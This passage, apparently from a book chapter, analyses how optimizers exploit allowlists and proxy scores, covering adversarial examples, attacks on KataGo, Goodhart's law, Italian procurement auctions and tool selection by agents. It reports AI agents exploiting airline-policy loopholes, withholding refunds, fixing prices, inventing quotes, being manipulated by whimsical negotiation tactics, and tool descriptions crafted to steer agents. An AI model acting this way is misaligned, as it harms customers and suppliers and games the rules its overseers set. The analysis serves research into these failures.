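where E is the average over images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a stricter aim. They let *S* be the set of allowed changes, such as all those of at most *ε* per pixel, and trained for

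min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

For each image, the inner maximization finds the allowed change *δ* that does the most damage, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to limit that damage. The inner maximum does not depend on how rare the worst change is, just as the risk from a maximizer does not depend on how rare the harmful options are.

A small value of this stricter objective is a guarantee about every allowed change, including changes nobody has thought of. This guarantee matches the stronger sense of a "safe" allowlist, in which every permitted option is safe. However, it covers only the changes in *S*, and other researchers have found errors from changes slightly larger than those covered in a network's training.

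The guarantee also depends on finding the true maximum, which is hard. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking repeated small steps toward higher loss, returning to *S* whenever a step left it. For a few images, they repeated this search from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended in many different places but at similar losses. This suggests that much worse changes are hard to find by this method, but it doesn't rule out isolated ones. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small color photographs. These 2017 figures show how much harder the stricter aim is to meet, even when the set is tiny and exactly defined.

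### How close the rare errors are

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used an artificial problem to test whether an optimizer that makes small improvements to an ordinary option is unlikely to come near a harmful one if harmful options are rare enough. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, was earlier titled "Adversarial Spheres" because its data were points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to decide which sphere each point was on.

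After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving along the sphere from random starting points, so every point they visited was as legitimate as the first. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the start. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

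"Adversarial Spheres" proves that any classifier with a small error rate at telling two concentric high-dimensional spheres apart has errors close to most points on the inner sphere. If the inner sphere has radius 1 and the classifier gets a fraction *p* of it right, the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*n*. Here *n* is the number of dimensions, and a fraction *p* of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its mean. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Making errors 100,000 times rarer, or one in 10 million, raises the limit only to about 0.23.

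This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap around one pole. Even then, a cap that covers 1% of the 500-dimensional sphere reaches down to a height of 0.10 above the equator, so it is close to most of the other points.

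The theorem applies only if the network makes some errors. A simpler network trained on unlimited data learned the problem perfectly and made none. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network from a perfect solution and trained it further. Its average loss fell, but errors appeared, because minimizing the average loss does not require keeping the worst-case loss low. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the original type of network.

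Real images are also less uniform than points on a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from a typical image. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry alone did not force them to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result likely does not explain adversarial examples in practice by itself. For allowlists, the result is a reason for caution about entries with hundreds of independent settings, but it has little bearing on an entry with three.

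### Legal moves in Go

Image attacks rely on changes that no camera would make. The board game Go is closer to everyday use of an allowlist, because the rules define the legal moves and each player chooses among them. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo, an open-source program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than the best humans.

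Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary could make only legal moves. It learned to win by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. It had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could use the network to evaluate any position and so predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead.

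The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a group of stones in a closed loop, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save any of it.

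The loop strategy, or cyclic attack, won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Their moves are poor against anyone who understands what is happening, so ordinary players would almost never try them.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend Go programs like KataGo against adversarial attacks. KataGo's developer had already added the first, by starting a small share of its training games from hand-made positions with loops. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's original design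 was at fault. They then trained new attackers against each finished defense. The following table gives the results. The result for the December 2023 network at its deeper setting comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
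| Hand-made examples (December 2023) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made examples (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
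| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses worked well against existing attacks. The original cyclic adversary never beat the version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples. But further training against that version raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defense. In a new attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones. The move apparently depended on a recapture, which a rule against repeating an earlier position prohibited.

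The table also shows some progress. Several attacks became weaker when the defender looked further ahead, and successful attacks took more computing power to find against the defenses. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The bottleneck is finding those attacks, since in the nine-round defense, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

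Researchers have seen the same pattern outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker trained to find inputs that fool a program for correcting errors in quantum computers. Retraining the program cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

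KataGo has since improved further, but in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview published in March 2026, its creator called the underlying research problem "still unsolved". Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more of them. He explained that rules of thumb for whether a group will survive work for ordinary groups but fail for loops, which are very rare in normal training games. Each loop can also combine with many other features of a position, so there are too many cases to cover by adding examples.

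KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is encouraging for typical positions, but the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to cyclic attacks, so changing the type of network may not be enough to prevent them.

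### Absurd offers in a coffee market

AI agents that buy and sell face a much larger set of possible moves than a Go program, because the other party can write anything in a message. Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft generated negotiating tactics that human testers would be unlikely to try, in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*. They had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from game theory to ancient trade routes, into about 12 tactics, roughly 30,000 in total. Many were absurd. Some cited invented treaties, and others claimed that the buyer's payment software couldn't go above a certain price.

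The researchers tested the tactics in a simulated market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, and the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 a bean left both better off. A seller that accepted less than $4 a bean would have done better by walking away.

When GPT-5 negotiated against itself without special tactics, neither side made a loss in any of 1,000 rounds. When the buyer used the generated tactics, GPT-5 made a loss as the seller in 0.5% of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. The difference for GPT-5 is unlikely to be luck, because if ordinary negotiations also had a 0.5% chance of a loss, the probability of seeing none in 1,000 rounds would be under 1%.

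These rates are averages over a large pool of tactics, and a buyer could look for the best ones. If 0.5% of the 30,000 tactics, or 150, worked reliably against GPT-5, a buyer who identified one could use it every time. If every tactic had the same 1-in-200 chance of working, searching the pool wouldn't help the buyer. The published averages fit both possibilities, so we can't tell from them how much a determined buyer could extract.

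Huang and colleagues suggest that the tactics worked because safety training and human testing concentrate on manipulation that would fool people. The models resisted familiar tactics, such as opening with an extreme price or appealing to authority. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from one very simple market and from models released in 2025. But people can make the mistake it describes when they write an allowlist, by checking the cases that come to mind and assuming that the rest are similar.

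### Attackers and ordinary optimizers

The analogy with allowlists is imperfect because most optimizers do not have an adversary's goal. The inner maximization in Mądry and colleagues' formula selects the most damaging member of the permitted set, whereas a purchasing program searches for a low price and a scheduler for a short working day. Such programs may never choose the most damaging option.

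Both kinds of search find the same options when errors raise the score. For example, the Go adversary's training rewarded winning and never required it to expose flaws in KataGo, but it found them because exploiting KataGo's blunders was easier than playing well. In the coffee market, a seller's mistake directly lowers the price the buyer pays. Ordinary errors that happened to raise a score produced Dantzig's vinegar and the optimizer's curse without any opponent.

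Errors that lower an option's score make an optimizer less likely to choose it. Suppose a delivery company's program picks the fastest route on an approved map. If the map shows an open bridge as closed, the program avoids it and the van arrives a few minutes late. If the map shows a closed bridge as open, the bridge may look like a shortcut, and the program will send vans to it. An attacker who wanted to delay the van could also pick the slowest permitted road, but a program looking for the fastest route would not.

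Often, raising the score increases harm through some settings and reduces it through others, and then the number of settings matters. Suppose an option has *n* settings, and moving any one of them by *ε* changes both the score and the harm by *εm*, though not always in the same direction. Let *p* be the share of settings for which a higher score also means more harm. An optimizer that moves every setting by *ε* toward a higher score changes the harm by *εmn*(2*p* − 1). If *p* is 1, it does what an attacker would do. If *p* is one half, the increases and decreases in harm cancel, and if *p* is lower, optimizing makes the option safer.

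If *p* is 51%, score and harm are almost unrelated, and the optimizer does only 2% as much harm as an attacker would. With 150,528 settings, that is still nearly eight times the effect of a typical random change. With 20 settings, it would be less than a tenth of that effect. A weak connection between score and harm can therefore matter much more when the permitted set is large.

An ordinary optimizer can do no more harm in one choice than the worst permitted option does. If a complete worst-case check finds no harmful options, that choice will be harmless however the optimizer scores them. If the check does find a harmful option, the next question is whether that option would also score well. The answer can change when sellers shape their offers to be chosen, because they have a reason to make bad options score highly.

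## When is an unusual choice harmful, and when is it useful?

A score can rank all the ordinary options correctly and still be wrong about a rare one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model can answer a question in three ways. Each answer has an acceptability, which is the chance that it is good enough for the person who asked, and a proxy score, which the developers use to choose between answers.

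| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly scores A above B, and these two make up 98% of the model's answers. Across all three answers, weighted by frequency, the correlation between score and acceptability is about 0.88, so developers who checked the proxy against a sample of ordinary answers would probably be pleased with it. But a maximizer chooses C, the rarest and worst answer. Average acceptability falls from 0.743 when the model answers normally to 0.4 when it always gives the top-scoring answer.

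C scores well because acceptability makes up only 60% of the proxy. The other 40% is a feature that raters rewarded even though it doesn't help users, and C has far more of it than A or B. C's lead over A is small enough that the maximizer would avoid this mistake and choose A if acceptability made up 62% of the score.

The result also depends on how hard the program searches. Suppose it draws several answers at random, each with its usual probability, and keeps the one with the highest score:

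| Answers drawn | Chance of ending up with C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.40 |

With four draws, the program usually finds A and rarely finds C. With 20, it does slightly worse than with no selection. Developers who tested only four draws would conclude that choosing by this proxy helps.

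### When the errors have heavier tails than the true values

Gans's example is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize the measure. Its three hand-picked answers can't show how often this happens. More general results depend on tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

As with the buyer's estimates, let each option's score *V* be its true value *μ* plus an error *ε*. Searching harder then means raising the score threshold for accepting an option. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Wealth is heavy-tailed, with some people owning many thousands of times the average, while height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

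Suppose the average score is zero and one option scores 8. If true values and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, a true value of 4 with an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 8, so the option is probably both good and lucky. Now suppose the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed curve, Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. A true value of 0 with an error of 8 is then about 240 times as likely as a true value of 4 with an error of 4, so the high score is probably almost all error.

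*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for each case, assuming that the error is independent of the true value, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true values have no ceiling, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, that average approaches what it would be with no selection.

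In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens on the way to these limits for several pairs of distributions. In some cases, both the true values and the errors follow power laws, a common kind of heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls as a fixed negative power of *x*. The score then becomes an almost perfect guide to true value among the top-scoring options if the errors have the lighter tail. If the errors have the heavier tail, higher scores among those options tend to go with lower true values.

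They also suggest a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If *ρ* is the correlation between score and true value across all options, keeping a smaller fraction of them than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995, and a maximizer with 1,000 options would need an even higher one because it keeps only the top 0.1%. The rule can be far too pessimistic. In one of their examples with two power laws, it would put the danger point at about one option in 256, but the reversal came only when the chooser kept about one in four million.

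### Wasted searches and harmful ones

Errors that don't depend on the options' true values can make a search useless, but they can't make it harmful on average. A better option is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, however heavy the tail of the errors. The options that clear it are therefore at least as good, on average, as a random draw from the full set, and harmful options are no more common among them than in the full set.

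A search can do worse than a random draw only if its errors are related to the true values, as in Gans's example, where the worst answer has the most of the irrelevant feature. The usual measures of accuracy can miss this relationship. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have heavier tails for worse options. As the optimizer searches harder, the average true value of the options it selects eventually falls without limit.

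Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for options more than one standard deviation from the average. For the ordinary options in between, its errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, which has light tails, with a standard deviation of two. The highest scores nearly always belong to ordinary options with large errors, so searching harder soon stops finding better options.

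Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two cases without assuming independence. In the first, true values and errors jointly follow bell curves, with variances *τ*² and *σ*² and covariance *c*, and true values vary more than errors. Among options scoring above a high threshold *t*, the average true value is then approximately

*t* × (*τ*² + *c*) / (*τ*² + *σ*² + 2*c*).

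With *c* = 0, the fraction is the shrinkage factor that corrects the optimizer's curse. Its numerator is the covariance between score and true value, so when both follow bell curves, a search keeps helping as long as the two were positively correlated at the start.

In their second case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst options. A hard search then drives the true value down to its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. So the weight of the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome will be.

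The following table combines results from the two papers.

| True values | Errors | Average true value as the search gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve, independent | Keeps rising |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the original average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail, independent | Keeps rising |
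| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, larger for worse options | Falls to the minimum |
| No lower limit | Heavier-tailed for worse options | Eventually falls without limit |

### Which case applies in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. They scored up to 30,000 pieces of text at a time, and the scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests, with one ambiguous result. If errors were also independent of true quality, hard optimization against such scores should keep improving the answers. But they note that in an earlier experiment with small reward models, strong optimization eventually made answers worse. They attribute this to errors and true quality being related, which suggests that the independence assumed by the reassuring theorems is often absent.

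In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance which case applies to general-purpose AI, because measuring the proxy's error would require a formula for what people really want, and nobody has one. They consider the harmful case a plausible default, since the error can grow along every dimension that the proxy leaves out, and they call for a limit on how hard such systems are optimized. Their argument that we can't know the tails is stronger than their argument that the tails are probably heavy. Not knowing the error's distribution is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of a heavy tail.

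The theorems describe limits, but every real permitted set is finite, so its scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed curve over the range it can reach. In an allowlist, this range depends on the entries. For example, an entry that lets an agent order up to ten chairs cuts off much of the tail that an entry with no maximum would allow.

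A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how large the loss can be even in a simple problem. A program recommends content to one user for 100 rounds, and the user's tastes drift toward whatever it has already shown. The score used to tune the program underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings, the score correlated with the user's true satisfaction at 0.8, but the setting with the highest score, 61,099, produced a satisfaction of only 986. The best setting would have produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

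### An airline ticket changed in two steps

Real agents' choices are harder to classify because people often disagree about the true value. For example, the company Sierra made τ²-bench, a test in which AI agents handle simulated customer service. In the airline part, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers on any ticket change cabins. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket asked to fly two days later, and Sierra expected the agent to refuse.

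Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, instead proposed upgrading the customer to a higher cabin and then changing the flights, since the policy allows flight changes on every ticket except basic economy. Each step was permitted, but the benchmark marked the answer wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that in other contexts, finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, where a model games its rules or objectives in unintended ways.

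Anthropic is more critical in the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety. It says the model exploited loopholes even when this conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. The card also describes a second loophole, in which the model canceled a basic economy booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". When Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent every path to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

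Whether the two-step change harmed the airline depends on why the airline had the rule. If the airline forbids changes so it can charge more for flexibility, a customer who pays for the upgrade and keeps it has bought what the airline was selling. But the system card notes that the model could also move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterward. If the airline then refunded the difference, the customer would get the flexibility for little or nothing, and the rule would no longer serve its purpose.

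The benchmark also shows that rejecting every unforeseen answer can hide differences between models. On the original airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a version that Anthropic had corrected, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, a difference of about ten points that the original scores didn't show. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes account for only part of the change.

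### Refunds and prices in a simulated business

Vending-Bench 2, a test from the safety-testing company Andon Labs, has a simpler score and has produced less benign results. An AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, manages stock and sets prices, and its score is the final bank balance. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with $3,839 and Claude Opus 4.5 with $4,967.

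Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to about $8,017 in February 2026. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models". In one case, it offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and didn't pay. A refund lowers the bank balance immediately, but the score doesn't count the customer's loss. A maximizer therefore pushes refunds to their limit, as it does the driver's hours of rest.

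Andon Labs also runs an "Arena" version in which several agents compete. Futurism reports that the agents' machines are at the same location, which leads to price wars, and that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. The agents didn't need to get around their software to do any of this, because they could already send emails and set prices, and a price-fixing proposal is an email with unusual contents.

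Later models varied in their behavior. In May 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models, and had dropped their other deceptive practices. It also performed worse. However, a model can do well without bad conduct. In an earlier Arena test, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 while refunding every customer, though it joined some price cartels.

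Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) gives one of the few figures for how often such behavior occurs. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The result also covers only one model in one company's simulations, where the agents had an obvious reason to collude, so it is weak evidence of how often agents exploit gaps in the rules of ordinary office tasks.

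That summer, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64. If customers always bought from the cheapest machine, it would have tripled Sol's sales, from a third of the total to all of it.

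Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, broke 11 truces, and paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It later proposed price floors despite having recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

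Some of these choices would have been illegal in a real business, even though the software permitted them. Unpaid refunds and price-fixing hurt customers, and invented quotes hurt suppliers. Sol's undercutting broke a promise to the other machines but saved customers a cent. The bank balance measured only how much each choice earned the agent that made it.

### What a narrower list gives up

Removing every unusual option from a list would prevent some of these harms, but would also remove some of the best options. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so unexpected that some commentators first took it for a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a human choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four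 games to one. If DeepMind had allowed only moves that a human expert would choose at least once in 1,000 similar positions, AlphaGo could not have played move 37.

AlphaGo scored moves by its estimated chance of winning, and its makers wanted it to win, so it could look for unusual moves without sacrificing anything the score left out. Its estimate could still have been wrong, as KataGo's was when it lost to cyclic attacks. But an unusual move that ranks high on a score so close to the real goal is more likely to be a discovery than an unusual way to raise a vending machine's bank balance is.

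Excluding options also does more harm when people have different needs. Gans compares a language model trained to give the best answers for one purpose with a system that keeps all its possible answers and chooses among them once it learns the user's purpose. If purposes vary and the training is strong enough, the second system does better on average. For the US Mint's dollar coins, an order limit low enough to stop the frequent fliers could also have stopped the laundromat owners. However, Gans assumes that the later choice uses the right score. With the faulty proxy in the three-answer example, removing C from the list would raise the maximizer's result from 0.4 to 0.9.

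Excluding unusual options can be especially harmful when true values are heavy-tailed, because a few exceptional options may then account for much of the total value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if the designers cap the gains and losses that count toward the program's score, it has no incentive to account for the very large ones. Similarly, an allowlist of familiar investments would miss the largest gains if they come from unfamiliar ones.

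In a variation on the three-answer example, an author must decide whether to keep answer C on the list, knowing only that it scores highest and that its acceptability is either 0.4 or 0.95. Without C, the maximizer chooses A, which has an acceptability of 0.9. Keeping C therefore gains 0.05 if its acceptability is 0.95 and loses 0.5 if it is 0.4. This raises expected acceptability only if the chance of the lower value is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

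The answer changes if someone can test C first and go back to A when the test goes badly. If a reliable test reduces acceptability by the equivalent of 0.01, C is worth keeping as long as the chance that it is bad is below 80%. The author can then permit many more unusual options, including some that will probably turn out badly. This works only for options that people can try without serious harm, such as a draft answer that a reviewer reads before it goes out, and not for a payment that nobody can recover.

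## What happens when vendors and tools compete to be chosen?

A supplier on an approved list earns money when a buyer picks it, so it has a reason to find out how the buyer chooses and adjust its offer. As a result, more and more of the highest-scoring options are ones that somebody designed to score high. This differs from Dantzig's case, where nobody had entered the vinegar in his data to get him to choose it.

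Suppose a buyer scores three approved suppliers whose products are worth 50, 45 and 40 points. Each supplier has ten hours to prepare its offer. An hour spent on the product raises its true value and its score by one point. An hour spent on the sales page raises only the score, but by three points. If all three work on their products, the best supplier wins and the buyer gets something worth 60. If only the weakest supplier works on its sales page instead, it wins with a score of 70, and the buyer gets something worth 40. Once the other two copy it, the scores are 80, 75 and 70. The suppliers are again ranked correctly and the best one wins, but the buyer gets something worth 50 instead of 60 because nobody spent time improving their product.

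### Three causes of a bad winner

A winning offer can disappoint even if the vendor did not adapt it to the buyer's rule. Suppose a town asks approved contractors to bid on repaving a road and takes the lowest price.

The winner's curse comes from honest mistakes. The lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost of the job, and the town suffers only if that contractor then cuts corners or asks for more money.

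Adverse selection occurs when a rule favors participants whose hidden traits make them bad choices. A contractor that would lose little by abandoning a job can bid €85,000 for work that will probably cost €100,000, hope that costs stay low, and threaten to walk away if they don't. A contractor with more to lose can't take that risk, so the unreliable one wins, even if it estimated the costs correctly.

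Firms can adapt to the rule, often called gaming it, even when they are reliable and no one has made a mistake. For example, a contractor might notice that the town compares only the price of the main job, then lower that price and charge more for extras.

Each problem has a different remedy. A better survey of the ground reduces the winner's curse, a deposit that the contractor can lose discourages unreliable bidders, and comparing bids with extras included removes the reward for shifting costs into the extras. But in all three cases the town sees a low bid followed by a disappointing job, so it may not know which remedy it needs.

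### Lowest price against average price in Turin

Italian public works auctions allow a rare comparison between a rule that rewards extreme bids and one that rejects them. Bidders offer a percentage discount from the reserve price, the most the authority will pay. In the early 2000s, most contracts below about €5 million had to be awarded by an "average bid auction", which automatically rejected the biggest discounts as unreliable.

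Its algorithm sets aside the top and bottom 10% of the discounts and averages the rest. It then averages the remaining discounts that are above this first average. The highest discount below the second average wins. Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 22 and 40%. The first average is 16.6% and the second is 19%, so the firm offering 18% wins.

This rule protects the authority from the 40% bid, but firms can also game it. If the firm offering 16% gets ten friendly firms to offer 11%, the two averages fall to 13.1 and 16.5, and it wins. Something like this apparently happened in Turin, where prosecutors accused about 95 firms of forming eight cartels to rig such auctions. In January 2003, after the case became public, the city began awarding contracts to the firm offering the highest discount that its engineers judged credible. The surrounding county followed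 two months later. The national government challenged the change in court, which kept other authorities from copying it until 2006.

*Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis 2013; published in a journal in 2014) used this accident of timing to compare the change in Turin's results with the change at similar authorities that kept the old rule. It looked mainly at simple roadworks.

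| Effect of switching to the highest credible discount | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, in % of reserve price | +12 to 14 | About +8 |
| Cost overrun, in % of reserve price | +4 to 7 | About a third as large, not significant |
| Delay, in % of the agreed time | +19 to 39 | About a third as large, not significant |
| Days between opening the bids and choosing a winner | +24 to 34 | +35 to 59 |

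The city got much lower prices but lost part of the saving afterward. The loss was at least half of the saving according to the paper's abstract, but between a third and a half according to the estimates in its text. The county saved less at the auction and lost less later, possibly because the time it spent checking bids increased by more than the city's did.

The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence on performance. When Decarolis allowed for each authority's trend over time, the discounts stayed significantly higher, but the effects on overruns and delays were no longer significant. The data also can't show whether the winner's curse, adverse selection or careless work after the award caused the overruns. Even with the overruns, Turin's projects were cheaper by about 8% of the reserve price.

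Decarolis (2017), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, estimated that average bid auctions, which throw out extreme bids, fail to select the lowest bidder about two thirds of the time. After the switch, the average number of bidders per auction in the city fell from 60 to 8. We would expect this drop if many of the earlier bidders were there to move the average.

### Asking about a suspiciously low bid

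EU law requires a public authority to question a bid that looks abnormally low instead of automatically accepting or rejecting it. Under Article 69 of the 2014 directive on public procurement (2014/24/EU), *Abnormally low tenders*, the authority must ask the bidder to explain the price. The bidder might point to a cheaper production method, unusually favorable conditions or an original design. The authority can reject the bid as too low only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily account for the price.

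The EU's top court has ruled that authorities must ask bidders to explain abnormally low bids. But the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells points out that, while authorities must identify and examine these bids, they have no express duty to reject them except for certain legal violations.

This procedure suits unusual options because a low price is ambiguous. A bidder with a new technique and a bidder who plans to renegotiate can submit the same price, and an algorithm that uses only the price can't distinguish them. In a later Italian dataset, authorities excluded the highest discount for unjustified costs in only about 10% of lowest-price auctions.

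Checking bids takes skilled staff. Decarolis put the extra cost at no more than about €19,000 per contract, based on two engineers working for 58 days, compared with savings of €80,000 to €100,000. But small authorities that rarely held auctions complained that they couldn't check bids effectively, and in 2011 Italy again allowed average bid auctions up to €5 million. Checking also gives up some of the saving, because firms bid less aggressively when they expect to have to justify a low price.

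Adaptation can also help the buyer if the score rewards what the buyer wants. In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) studied a buyer that began rating its suppliers and counting past performance as well as price. Compliance with safety and quality standards rose from 25% to 90% of the points that auditors checked, at virtually no cost to the buyer. Every supplier improved, so the rise came from suppliers adapting to the new score and not just from the buyer picking better ones.

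### Tools that advertise to AI agents

An AI agent that can use several tools for the same job usually chooses between them by reading their names and descriptions. The tools' developers write these, and may earn more if their tools are used more. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave models a request and two copies of the tool it required, identical except that one had an edited description. They ran every test with the copies in both orders.

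The most effective single edit added a sentence that called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and said that models should call it whenever possible. With this sentence, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78% of tests and the original in 11%. When the description said the tool was actively maintained, GPT-4.1 used it about 4.3 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used it 1.8 times as often. Adding that Google had developed the tool led GPT-4.1 to use it 1.4 times as often, but made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B. With several edits combined, both models used the edited copy more than 11 times as often as the original.

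The advantage came from being the only tool to advertise. Across ten models, a tool with the assertive sentence beat the original by 82% to 7%, but against a rival that combined several edits, it got 37% to the rival's 38%. If every developer made such edits, the descriptions would be longer and less informative to the agent.

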